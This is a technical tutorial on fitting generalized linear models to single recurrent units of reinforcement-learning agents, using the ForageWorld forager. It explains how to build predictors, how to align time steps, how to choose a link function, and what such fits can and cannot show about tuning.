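# Fitting generalized linear models to single recurrent units in reinforcement learning agents, and what the fits do and do not show about tuning

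## What is fitted, to what, and why

A generalized linear model (GLM) is a regression that predicts one measured quantity from a weighted sum of others. Neuroscientists use GLMs to work out what a single neuron responds to. They record the neuron while an animal moves about, regress its firing on the animal's position, speed or surroundings, and call the neuron "tuned" to whatever predicts its firing. Some researchers now apply the same method to artificial agents. They record the elements (units) of a trained agent's neural network while the agent acts, then regress each unit's activity on the agent's behavior and surroundings.

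Suppose an agent forages for food on a square grid, and one of its 512 units, number 137, is more active when the agent is in the north. In a regression, the agent's north–south position predicts a good part of the unit's variation, even in held-out episodes. This does not establish that unit 137 represents latitude, or that the agent uses the unit to navigate. The agent may tend to reach the north late in an episode, in which case the unit could be tracking elapsed time, hunger or nightfall instead. Even if the unit does track latitude, the regression does not show whether the agent's behavior depends on the unit.

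### An agent that has to remember

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent is not told which action would have been right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the difference from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. The agent therefore has to try things. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives the example of a bird that must choose between searching a new field and returning to the one that had many worms yesterday.

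Two functions describe such an agent. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function is the reward it can expect from $s$ onwards if it keeps to that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} \;\Big|\; s_t = s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks distant rewards. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

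The 512-unit forager comes from *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* by Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), who built a grid world called ForageWorld for it. The arena is 96 by 96 cells and contains cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators that chase the agent. The reward formula gives 0.5 per step if the agent's health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one below half. When the agent dies, the next episode starts in a newly generated arena.

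The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around itself, which is 99 of the arena's 9,216 cells, or about 1%. The environment is therefore partially observable, meaning that the observation $o_t$ leaves out most of the state $s_t$. Two identical views can call for opposite moves if the agent earlier passed a herd of cows to the east in one case and to the west in the other. A policy that uses only the current view can't distinguish these cases, so the agent needs a policy that depends on everything it has observed so far, $\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without memory, the agents often got stuck in local loops and died much sooner.

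A recurrent network supplies the memory by feeding its own past activity back in. Each unit holds a single number, which Botvinick and colleagues liken to a neuron's spike rate, and the vector of all 512 numbers at step $t$ is the hidden state, $h_t$. The forager uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design that Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. In the notation of Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, but with $o_t$ for the input and the terms regrouped, unit $j$ changes at each step by

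$$h_t^j = h_{t-1}^j + z_t^j\,\big(\tilde h_t^j - h_{t-1}^j\big)$$

where

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z o_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r o_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$W$ and $U$ are learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. In ForageWorld, the observation first passes through one ordinary network layer. The update gate $z$ sets how far the unit moves from its old value towards a candidate value, $\tilde h$. The unit keeps its old value when $z$ is near 0 and takes the candidate value when $z$ is near 1. The reset gate $r$ controls how much the previous hidden state contributes to the candidate. Where $r$ is near 0, the candidate depends only on the current input.

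Cho and colleagues define $z$ the other way round, so that a $z$ near 1 means "hold". The GRU in Flax, a neural network library, uses the same definition. Anyone who records the gates along with the units has to check which definition the code uses.

Even before training, the equation keeps every unit between −1 and 1, because the hidden state starts at zero and the candidate lies in that range. Unlike a firing rate, a unit's value can be negative. Units can differ greatly in speed because each has its own gates. If $z$ stayed at 0.01, the contribution of a unit's old value would take about 69 steps to halve; at 0.5, it would take one. A slow unit will therefore tend to correlate with other slowly changing variables, such as hunger or the agent's position, whatever its function in the network.

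Two separate output heads compute the policy and the value estimate from $h_t$. Unlike the older long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, a GRU has no output gate that hides part of its state, so the $h_t$ that a researcher records is exactly what the heads receive. The standard ForageWorld agent also has a third head, trained to output the agent's position relative to its starting point. This training could explain why a unit seems to follow latitude.

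### The regression

A GLM with $K$ predictors has the form

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y_t]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, x_{k,t}, \qquad y_t \sim \mathcal{D}$$

Here $y_t$ is the response at step $t$, the $x_{k,t}$ are the predictors, and the $\beta_k$ are the weights to be fitted. Applying the inverse of the link function $g$ to the weighted sum of the predictors gives the expected response, and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes how the actual responses vary around it. A GLM with a normal distribution and an identity link is ordinary linear regression, and one with binary responses and a logit link is logistic regression. For spike counts, the usual choice is a Poisson distribution with a logarithmic link.

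Suppose the response is $h_t^{137}$, the activity of unit 137 at time $t$, and the predictor is latitude, scaled from −1 at the southern edge to 1 at the northern edge. A fit might return an intercept of 0.05 and a weight of 0.4, which gives an expected activity of −0.35 at the southern edge and 0.45 at the northern edge. If the researcher adds hunger and elapsed time as predictors, the weight on latitude is the expected change in activity per unit of latitude with those two held fixed, and it may shrink to zero.

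"Linear" refers only to the weights. A researcher can divide the arena into bins and give each bin its own predictor, equal to 1 when the agent is in that bin and 0 otherwise. The model can then fit a unit that is active in any set of bins, as well as one whose activity rises steadily northwards.

### Which way the prediction runs

Papers on agents use GLMs and closely related models for three different purposes, which are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' table of methods lists GLMs under both inferring the agent's goals and analyzing its internal representations, but these are different regressions on different data.

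| Model | What it predicts | From what | One row of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | The activity of one unit | Behavioural and task variables | One time step |
| Decoder | A behavioural or task variable | The activity of many units | One time step |
| Choice GLM | The agent's decision | Task variables, with no unit activity | One option at a decision |

The regression on unit 137 is an encoding model. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a blog post also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe fits of this kind for ForageWorld that predict single-unit activity from position bins.

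A decoder reverses the direction of an encoding model, predicting a variable from the activity of the units. The ForageWorld decoders use ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the agent's displacement along each axis of the grid, some number of steps in the past or future, from all 512 units. An encoding model and a decoder can give quite different impressions of the same network, because a variable can be decodable even when no single unit is strongly tuned to it. If latitude accounted for only 1% of each unit's variance, and the rest were noise independent from unit to unit, encoding models would show only weak tuning to latitude in every unit. Yet a linear decoder using all 512 units would recover about 84% of the variance of latitude, because pooling averages out the noise. Real units share much of their variation, so pooling would usually help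 less.

The choice GLM predicts the agents' choices without using any unit activity. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted this model, with a logit link, to 7,978 observations from five agents. The response was whether the agent chose a given food patch, and the predictors described the agent's history with that patch, including how recently it had been there, how many cows it had seen there and how often it had met predators there. A negative weight on predator encounters means that the agents tend to avoid patches where they have met predators. It cannot show which units hold the memory of those encounters, or whether any single unit does.

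### From spike trains to agents

The method was developed on neural spike data. Truccolo and colleagues (2005) put a neuron's own recent spiking, the activity of its neighbours and outside variables such as movement into one regression. Pillow and colleagues (2008) fitted models of this family to a whole population of cells in the retina, with terms for the influence of each cell on the others. A later study of the retina, *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, uses the standard model, which filters the stimulus, adds a filter on the cell's spike history, passes the result through a fixed nonlinearity to get a firing rate, and draws spikes from a Poisson process. The researchers then inverted the fitted model to reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes. They said they were testing how well an ideal decoder could do, not claiming that the brain performs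 this inversion. Similarly, decoding a variable from an agent's hidden state does not show that the agent itself decodes it.

The term "generalized linear model" has since taken on a looser meaning. In *Retinal ganglion cells undergo cell type—specific functional changes in a computational model*, it refers to a weighted sum of stimulus frames followed by a rectifier (which sets negative values to zero), trained by gradient descent on squared error, with no spike distribution. This is close to what one would fit to an artificial unit, whose output is a continuous number rather than a spike.

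According to Botvinick and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent agent on decision tasks that other laboratories had given to monkeys. They found units whose activity resembled that of recorded neurons, including neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that track the value of the option the monkey prefers. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) went further and treated a simulated rat as an experimental animal, although they mainly compared whole populations of units rather than fitting regressions to single units. Indiana University's project page *Behavioral experiments* also uses the vocabulary of neuroscience, describing an agent whose hidden units "become tuned" to different amounts of accumulated evidence.

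Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) note in *ForageWorld*, a conference abstract, that recording an animal's neurons in a natural setting is hard. In an agent, the researcher can record every unit at every step without electrode noise, and can run more episodes to get more data. Ten thousand steps of the forager yield over five million activity values. Fitting also takes very little compute. With the predictors in a matrix $X$ and the hidden states in a matrix $H$, ordinary least squares gives the weights for all 512 units at once, as $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top H$. Merel and colleagues add that the connections, the sources of variance and the training objectives are all known, which they call "a rare ground truth" for testing the analyses.

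Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's standard analyses to a simulated microprocessor and learned little about how it works. Merel and colleagues reply that this criticism is partly misdirected, because the methods were meant for brains and for the kinds of architecture that researchers think matter in biological control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that if the tools fail on an agent whose internals are fully observable, they can hardly be of much use on a brain. Both replies are reasons to try the tools on agents, but they don't justify trusting a particular fit. Being able to run fits quickly makes this problem worse, because 512 units and thirty logged variables give over 15,000 pairs, and some will look impressive by chance.

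### What a good fit might mean

The weakest claim about unit 137 is that latitude predicts its activity. This claim describes an association in the recorded data, so a regression can support it directly, provided that the score remains good on held-out data and no variable correlated with latitude explains the activity better.

A stronger claim is that the unit carries latitude because of what the agent learned. An untrained GRU with random weights also receives observations and remembers them for a while, so its units will track some features of the world by chance. The researcher has to show that training made a difference, and then ask which part of the training did. If the cause was the extra head that learned to report position, then the researchers trained the network to produce a position signal, which is a different finding from a map that developed because the agent needed to eat.

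The strongest claim is that the agent uses unit 137 for latitude. Passive recording cannot establish this, because a unit may follow a variable that the heads ignore. Testing the claim requires interfering with the unit while the agent runs. Merel and colleagues did this to groups of units in their virtual rodent by clamping them to their average values. Clamping 64 units in the layer nearest the motor output disrupted a spinning jump, while clamping units in an earlier layer left the jump intact, though the rodent sometimes missed its target. For unit 137, clamping would have to cause errors that concern north and south to tie the unit to latitude. If the agent merely starved, that would show only that it had lost something it needed.

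Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, but the last does not imply the one before it. A unit might happen to follow latitude because of its initial weights, and the output heads might then learn to exploit it. The agent would then use a dependence that the unit never had to learn. A more common problem is that one phrase covers all the claims. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that they used GLMs to predict single units from position bins, and so to find what share of the network "was being used to encode current position". The regression they describe is evidence that position predicts the units' activity. "Used" is ordinary shorthand among neuroscientists, but a reader can easily take it for the strongest claim, that the agent uses this dependence.

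## Recording the agent and building the predictors

Fitting a model to unit 137 requires two tables, each with one row per time step. One holds the hidden states, and the other, the design matrix, holds the variables that might explain them. Mistakes in these tables are hard to spot later because a badly timed or circular predictor can produce a better fit than a sound one.

### Making the recording

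Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed their agents' behavior in held-out test arenas, with the network weights frozen. Their training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the weights after every 64 steps of play, so a 6,400-step episode recorded during training would come from 100 slightly different networks. A regression on unit 137 would average over all of them.

The recording should cover many new arenas. If the only lake in an arena lies in the north, a unit that responds to water will look tuned to latitude, however long the agent is recorded there. Other arenas have lakes in different places, so adding episodes in those arenas weakens the association between water and latitude. Adding steps to one episode helps much less, because the agent moves at most one cell per step and consecutive rows of data are nearly identical.

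At each step, the ForageWorld code logs the full hidden state and 33 other quantities, from the agent's health to the distance of the nearest cow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact positions of all trees, rocks and lakes, so distance to water is missing from the possible predictors. If unit 137's activity varies with distance to water, the fit will attribute that variation to whichever logged variables change with that distance.

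The researcher should also record how the agent chose its actions. The agent can draw an action at random according to the policy's probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy choice). A sampling agent reaches more situations, so more combinations of predictors appear in the data. Its actions are also partly random, so the hidden state does not fully determine them.

If nobody recorded whether the agent sampled its actions or chose them greedily, you can tell from the logs. They include the log probability of the chosen action and the policy's entropy, $H_t = -\sum_a \pi_t(a)\log \pi_t(a)$, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly. If the agent sampled, the sum of these two quantities averages zero. If it chose greedily, the sum is never negative and is positive at nearly every step.

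Randomness during training also affects the units themselves. Makino (2022), in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, trained agents with and without a bonus for high policy entropy. Individual units were more broadly tuned to movement direction in the agents that received the bonus. ForageWorld's training also includes an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01, so anyone comparing tuning widths between two agents should check that this setting was the same for both.

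### Lining up the time steps

Each step of the agent follows a fixed order:

$$(o_t,\ h_{t-1}) \;\longrightarrow\; h_t \;\longrightarrow\; \pi_t \;\longrightarrow\; a_t \;\longrightarrow\; s_{t+1} \;\longrightarrow\; o_{t+1}$$

The observation $o_t$ affects $h_t$ within the same step, so the two belong in the same row. Neurons respond with a delay, so *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations* (2025), which fits GLMs to neurons in the visual cortex, includes visual latency as an adjustable setting. A single-layer GRU has no such fixed delay, but a unit may still respond late if the information has to pass through other units first.

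The agent chooses the action $a_t$ after computing $h_t$. Suppose the policy head gives "move north" a higher probability whenever unit 137 is high. A regression of $h_t^{137}$ on $a_t$ will then show more activity on steps when the agent moves north, even if the unit does not respond to movement. A researcher might mistake this effect of the policy head for tuning to northward movement.

Using the previous action, $a_{t-1}$, is only a partial repair. The agent drew that action from $h_{t-1}$, and a slow unit keeps most of its old value for another step, along with most of its correlation with the action. The part of a sampled action that is new to the network is the random part, which the researcher can isolate by subtracting the policy's probability from a 0/1 indicator of the action:

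$$\epsilon_{t-1}(a) = \mathbb{1}[a_{t-1} = a] - \pi_{t-1}(a)$$

This difference has mean zero for every value of $h_{t-1}$. Apart from chance, any relation between the difference and $h_t$ must therefore come from the action's effect on the agent's next observation. The logs contain only the probability of the chosen action, but the frozen policy head can recompute the others from $h_{t-1}$. The method fails for a greedy agent because $h_{t-1}$ determines its action.

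The code may also save the hidden state that entered the GRU at step $t$ instead of the one that left it. This one-step error barely matters for position, since the agent moves by one cell at most, but it can swap cause and effect for actions and meals. To check the alignment, the researcher can run the frozen policy head on the saved states and confirm that it reproduces the logged log probabilities.

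### Predictors that the network itself produces

The value estimate, the policy entropy and the predicted position in the ForageWorld logs are all computed from $h_t$ by the output heads. For simplicity, take a linear value head, $V_t = b + \sum_k w_k h_t^k$. A regression of unit $j$ on $V_t$ then has the slope

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h^j, V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)} = \frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Var}(h^j) + \sum_{k \ne j} w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(h^j, h^k)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}$$

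The term $w_j\,\mathrm{Var}(h^j)$ appears because $V$ is computed partly from unit $j$. The sum over the other units can produce a slope even when $w_j = 0$, if unit $j$ covaries with units that have nonzero weights. Neither term shows that the unit responds to the agent's prospects in the world. In the extreme case, using 512 independent linear readouts of $h_t$ as predictors would fit every unit perfectly, even in an untrained network.

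Makino's study compares activity with value in both mice and artificial agents, and the comparison is less circular for the mice. Makino estimated the mice's values from behavior, as the discounted time left until the reward from each location. The agents' values came from the same kind of network output that the hidden units feed, so some resemblance between units and values was inevitable. The share of units that matched the values grew as the agents learned. This increase is more informative than the match itself, because the built-in link between units and output was already there early in training.

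For the forager, the researcher can replace the value estimate with the discounted sum of the rewards the agent went on to receive. This sum still depends on the hidden state $h_t$ through the agent's later actions, but it also depends on what the predators and cows did, so it is not a function of $h_t$ alone.

Output variables are still informative when the question is about the output. The forager's predicted position sometimes differs from its true position, and a model that contains both can show which one unit 137 follows when they differ. If the predicted position does better, the unit varies with the network's estimate, including its errors. That would be a finding about how the network builds its estimate, but using the same fit as evidence that the unit responds to the agent's location would be circular.

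### Turning variables into columns

A single column can only fit a unit whose activity changes in proportion to the variable, so most variables need several.

**Position.** *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. The paper bins each position variable on a 6 by 6 grid, which gives 36 columns per variable in the design matrix. The columns use one-hot coding, so if the patient's avatar is in the second row and third column of the grid, column 9 of the matrix contains a 1 and the other 35 contain 0. Adding the position of one prey doubles the number of columns to 72. If the prey is in the fifth row and first column of the grid, column 61 also contains a 1. Each row of the matrix is one time sample,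 and the samples from all successful trials follow one another.

The avatar's 36 columns add up to 1 in every row, and so do the prey's, so adding 0.2 to every avatar weight and subtracting 0.2 from every prey weight would leave the predictions unchanged. A single weight means little by itself, and the researcher should compare bins within one map. Including an intercept and dropping one bin from each map gives the weights a fixed baseline.

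On ForageWorld's 96 by 96 arena, a 6 by 6 grid would have bins of 16 by 16 cells, each larger than the agent's field of view. A unit active only in an area five cells wide would look weakly tuned to one large bin. A 12 by 12 grid needs 144 columns, and a grid with one bin per cell needs 9,216. Makino used a 10 by 10 grid of overlapping bumps instead of hard-edged bins, which gives a smooth map with 100 columns.

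Chericoni and colleagues also fitted separate maps for the "chosen" and "unchosen" prey, labeled by which one the patient eventually caught. The labels therefore depend on the trial's outcome, even at its start. The equivalent for the forager would be its distance to the food patch it visits next, which depends on actions drawn from later hidden states. Such a predictor can help test whether a unit carries information about a coming choice, but the agent could not have observed it.

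**Direction.** The columns for an angle $\theta$ have to join up at the ends, because 359° and 1° are neighbors. The pair $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ achieves this, since

$$a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}\,\cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

which has a single broad peak at the angle $\varphi$. Narrower tuning needs more columns. Makino used eight direction bins, 45° apart, and entered the speed of movement in the bin for the current direction. The forager moves in only four directions, so four one-hot columns cover its last move. The bearing of its starting point can take many more values, and there the sine and cosine are useful.

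**Distance.** A unit may respond strongly to whether a cow is two or four cells away and not at all to whether it is 42 or 44 away. Raised cosines can capture this. Each one is a smooth bump around a center $c_k$:

$$b_k(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + \cos\big(\pi (d - c_k)/w\big)\Big] \quad \text{if } |d - c_k| < w, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With centers four cells apart and $w = 4$, a cow at distance 5 gives 0.85 in the column centered on 4 and 0.15 in the column centered on 8. The fitted curve then changes smoothly, without the jumps that bins produce. Splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, also avoid these jumps.

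The log includes the distance to the nearest cow even when the agent can't see it. The view extends four cells along one axis and five along the other, so a cow more than nine moves away is out of sight. Separate sets of distance columns for visible and hidden cows are useful because tuning to a visible cow may be a direct response to the observation, whereas tuning to a hidden one requires memory or some other variable correlated with the distance.

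**Events.** A meal is a single moment, but its effect on a unit may last for many steps. If $e_t$ is 1 when the agent eats and 0 otherwise, copies of $e$ shifted in time let the regression estimate the shape of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t^j] = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, e_{t-k}$$

Locantore, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed representations of choice direction and outcome by GABA/glutamate cotransmitting neurons*, used such a model for neural activity in mice that chose between two water ports. They shifted each event by up to 20 samples of 54 milliseconds in both directions, which gave 41 columns per event and 410 for their ten event variables. Makino covered two seconds on either side of an event with six raised cosines, instead of the roughly 23 columns needed for one per imaging frame.

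Shifting predictors both forward and backward in time suits animal recordings, because an animal's neurons may become active in preparation for a movement. In the agent, columns that relate activity to a later meal bring back the problem of outputs, because the agent's own actions lead to the meal. To find out whether a unit responds to eating, the researcher keeps only lags of one step or more, since a meal at step $t$ first changes the observed food level at $t+1$.

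Lagged predictors also have to stop at the edge of an episode, because the forager's hidden state resets to zero after it dies, so a meal in one episode can't affect any unit in the next. When a window of shifts crossed from one trial to the next, Locantore and colleagues included the overlapping data in both trials, but they were recording from mice, whose brains carry activity from trial to trial.

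**Counters.** The forager eats about once every 95 steps, so a kernel with one column per lag would need nearly a hundred columns to cover that interval. A counter of steps since the last meal needs only one column, or a few if the researcher expands it into raised cosines. The counter has no value before the first meal, so a separate 0/1 column is needed to mark those rows.

ForageWorld also has timers that determine when the agent next loses a point of food, drink or energy. The agent observes these levels but not the timers, so if a unit follows a timer closely, the network must be reconstructing it from earlier observations.

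### Where the agent goes

The agent's policy determines how many rows each position bin receives. The foragers start at the center of the arena and explore in widening loops, occasionally returning to their starting point, so the central bins fill first. An episode in which the agent dies early may add nothing to the outer bins. The data from the edge then come from late in the episodes the agent survived, so tuning to elapsed time can again be mistaken for tuning to place.

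Sleep adds to the imbalance. The agents slept for about a quarter of all steps (0.262), typically in corners where predators are less likely to reach them. They can't move while asleep, so a few cells collect long runs of almost identical rows. A bin with 500 rows from a single nap provides much less information about position than one with 500 rows from 50 visits, so the number of visits is worth reporting alongside the number of steps.

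Even many visits to a place may not be enough to show that a unit is tuned to it if the agent always arrives by the same route. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) maps the units of a recurrent model by averaging each unit's activity over visits to the nodes of a branching maze, and notes that tuning in the recurrent state can reflect the accumulated context of the trajectory. A unit whose activity depends on the route would then look tuned to the place where the route ends.

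If the agent never enters a bin, that bin's column in $X$ is all zeros. The data then can't determine its weight, and the matrix $X^\top X$ in the least-squares formula has no inverse. The researcher should leave the bin blank on the map, because a zero would look like a measured weight. A rarely visited bin gets a noisy weight. If rows were independent, a bin with 4 rows would have a standard error ten times that of a bin with 400, and a penalized fit would pull the smaller bin's weight harder towards zero or towards the weights of neighboring bins.

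More episodes or larger bins help with both problems. Random starting positions would also make the coverage more even, and Makino's task used them for the object that mice moved around an arena. They are riskier for the forager because it always started at the center during training and its position head measures displacement from the start. Its units might behave differently if it started near the edge.

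Another difficulty is that the agent can see the arena's edge from a few cells away. Near the edge, position is therefore partly an input, whereas in the middle of the arena the network has to infer it from landmarks or memory. *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations* excludes the last 6 cm of a corridor for a similar reason, since the view of its end almost determines the animal's position there. For the forager, the researcher could drop the rows of data in which the edge is visible and check whether the tuning to latitude remains.

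Occupancy also changes over training, as agents learn to survive and travel further. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared decoding across training stages using only steps 1,000 to 6,000 in each arena, because the less trained agents died sooner. Without a common window, a difference in tuning between two stages might only reflect how long the agents had lived and where they had been.

### Units that do not change

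Some of the forager's units remain inactive for entire episodes. A regression can't be scored on such a unit in the usual way, because $R^2$ compares the model's errors with the unit's own variation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (h_t - \hat h_t)^2}{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2}$$

If the unit's activity is constant, the denominator of $R^2$ is zero and the score is undefined. Rounding errors may instead leave a tiny denominator, and the score can then be a negative number large enough to dominate any average across units or episodes. A test for low activity would miss some of these cases, since a GRU unit can also be stuck at 0.98. The researcher should test for low variance instead, with a threshold set before fitting.

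Pooling the test episodes before computing $R^2$ lets the researcher score units that are silent in some episodes and active in others. These units are worth examining because they may track a rare event, such as crafting a sword. Units that stay constant throughout can't be scored, and the researcher should report how many there were. If 150 of 512 units pass a tuning test and 60 are constant, the tuned share is 29% of all units but 33% of those that vary. Makino similarly analyzed only mouse neurons whose activity passed a threshold at least once in each session.

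### Variables for the forager

In the table below, an input is part of the observation $o_t$, and an output is something the network computes from a hidden state. Body state consists of facts about the agent, and world state consists of facts about its surroundings. Some variables have two labels because the agent observes parts of both states.

| Variable | Kind | How it enters the design matrix | Caution |
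|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cows or predators on screen | Input | One column per count | The unit can respond in the same step |
| Distance to nearest cow or predator | World state; input when visible | Raised cosines, in separate sets for visible and hidden animals | The log includes animals that the agent can't see |
| Position in the arena | World state | 36 one-hot bins | Partly visible near the edge |
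| Bearing of the starting point | World state | Sine and cosine | Position determines it completely |
| Light level | World state | One column or a few raised cosines | Changes slowly, as many units do |
| Steps since the episode began | World state | Raised cosines | Outer bins contain mostly late steps |
| Health, food, drink, energy | Body state and input | One column each | The agent observes these levels directly |
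| Hunger, thirst, fatigue and recovery timers | Body state | One column or a few raised cosines each | The agent does not observe them |
| Asleep or awake | Body state | One 0/1 column | Depends on the agent's earlier actions |
| Steps since the last meal | Body state | Counter, plus a 0/1 column for "no meal yet" | Restart it with each episode |
| Previous action | Output | One-hot, minus the policy's probabilities | The raw action carries information from $h_{t-1}$ |
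| Current action and its log probability | Output | Leave out | Comes from $h_t$ |
| Value estimate and policy entropy | Output | Leave out; use rewards received in place of value | Comes from $h_t$ |
| Predicted position | Output | 36 one-hot bins, alongside true position | Bears only on how the network forms its estimate |

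## Choosing and fitting the model for one unit

To fit unit 137, the researcher has to choose a link function and a response distribution. Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*, used the standard pair for spike counts, a logarithmic link and a Poisson distribution, for mice that had learned to lick for water about a second after a touch to one whisker. They counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond bins and modeled the count as

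$$y_t \sim \mathrm{Poisson}\big(e^{x_t \beta}\big)$$

where $x_t$ is a row of 50 predictors, including the task's cues, the animal's movements and the outcome of the previous trial. A spike count is always zero or a positive whole number, and the Poisson distribution covers exactly those values. The exponential keeps the expected count positive.

### Why the spike-count model does not suit a GRU

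A GRU unit's activity is a continuous number between −1 and 1. A Poisson distribution covers only non-negative whole numbers, so it would give zero probability to an activity of −0.35 in unit 137. The model's exponential function also can't produce a negative expected value, and it has no upper limit, so the model could predict an activity of 3.

Software that accepts negative responses causes a worse problem, because the fitted weights can diverge. For a position bin with mean activity $m$ and weight $\eta$, the Poisson log-likelihood per row is $m\eta - e^{\eta}$, plus a term that doesn't depend on $\eta$. If $m$ is −0.35, this expression keeps growing as $\eta$ falls, so the fitted weight diverges to minus infinity.

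Adding 1 to every value removes the negative numbers, but the Poisson model's assumption about variance is still false. A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so the predicted variance is greatest when the unit's activity is near the top of its range, where a unit that couldn't exceed 1 before the shift has hardly any room to vary.

The scatter around the fitted values also has a different origin in a GRU than in a neuron. A neuron may respond differently to two presentations of the same stimulus, and the Poisson distribution is a rough model of that noise. In a GRU, $o_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ fully determine $h_t$, so any scatter comes from information the predictors leave out or from a model of the wrong shape. The distribution is a convenient approximation to those errors, and the researcher can choose it to suit the range and shape of the unit's activity.

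### A model for each kind of unit

For most GRU units, a normal distribution with an identity link (ordinary linear regression) is a reasonable start. Its weights are easy to read because they are in units of activity. But its predictions can fall outside the unit's range of −1 to 1. For example, if one map contributes 0.7 in the north and another contributes 0.6 near a cow, the model predicts 1.3 for a cow in the north. If many predictions fall outside the range, the unit probably needs a link that flattens out.

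The logit link does this after the researcher rescales the activity to run from 0 to 1, as $p_t = (h_t + 1)/2$. Converting the model's prediction back to the original scale gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t] = \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\, x_t\beta\big)$$

The model is a weighted sum passed through a tanh, like the GRU's own candidate value. It closely resembles a unit whose update gate stays near 1, because that unit takes on the candidate value at every step. A unit that updates slowly is a running average of past candidates, and no fixed link function describes it exactly.

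Under the logit link, the effect of a predictor depends on the unit's current expected activity. Raising the weighted sum from 0 to 1 moves the expected activity from 0 to 0.46, while raising it from 3 to 4 moves it only from 0.91 to 0.96. For a unit whose activity stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the curve is nearly straight, so the identity link is adequate.

The GLM applies the link to the expected activity and leaves the data unchanged. This avoids the distortion that comes from transforming the activity first, as $\log\frac{1+h_t}{1-h_t}$, and then running a linear regression. The transformation stretches tiny differences near the limits, so 0.98 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.9. A value that the computer has rounded to 1 becomes infinite.

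Some recurrent networks replace the tanh with a rectifier, $h_t = \max(0, \cdot)$, so a unit is exactly zero on many steps and positive on the rest. Calcium imaging, which infers neural activity from fluorescence, produces similar data after processing. *A zero-inflated gamma model for deconvolved calcium imaging traces* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) models such data in two parts. The response is zero with probability $1 - q(x)$ and otherwise comes from a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a long right tail. Small neural networks compute $q$ and the gamma's two parameters from the predictors $x$. A simpler version uses a logistic regression for whether the unit is active and a gamma regression with a logarithmic link for how active it is.

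The two parts separate cases that a single average would merge. A unit that is active on 20% of steps, and averages 0.5 when active, has a mean of 0.1. So does a unit that is active on 50% of steps and averages 0.2 when active. If a unit's mean doubles when a predator is near, the two-part model shows whether the unit is active more often or more strongly. Forecasting demand for spare parts involves the same problem. *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting* gives the example of a squared-error model that predicts sales of 0.8 when sales are usually 0 and an actual sale is 10.

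Wei and colleagues compared their two-part model with Poisson, gamma and Bernoulli models on 215 simulated neurons. The Poisson and gamma models reproduced the average responses well, but only the two-part model also reproduced their variability. When used to decode a simulated animal's heading, the Poisson and gamma models gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. A fit that assumes the wrong distribution can therefore produce a fairly accurate tuning curve with incorrect error bars.

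In an artificial network, one can also record the weighted sum before the rectifier. This sum is continuous and has no excess of zeros, so linear regression suits it better. But the rest of the network receives only the rectified output. If the sum tracked latitude closely while staying below zero, the rest of the network would get none of that information.

**LSTM units.** Each LSTM unit has two values, a cell state $c_t$ and an output $h_t = \omega_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where the output gate $\omega_t$ lies between 0 and 1. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) describes the cell state as an "unexposed memory vector", because the next layer receives only $h_t$. Like a GRU unit's output, $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so the same models suit it.

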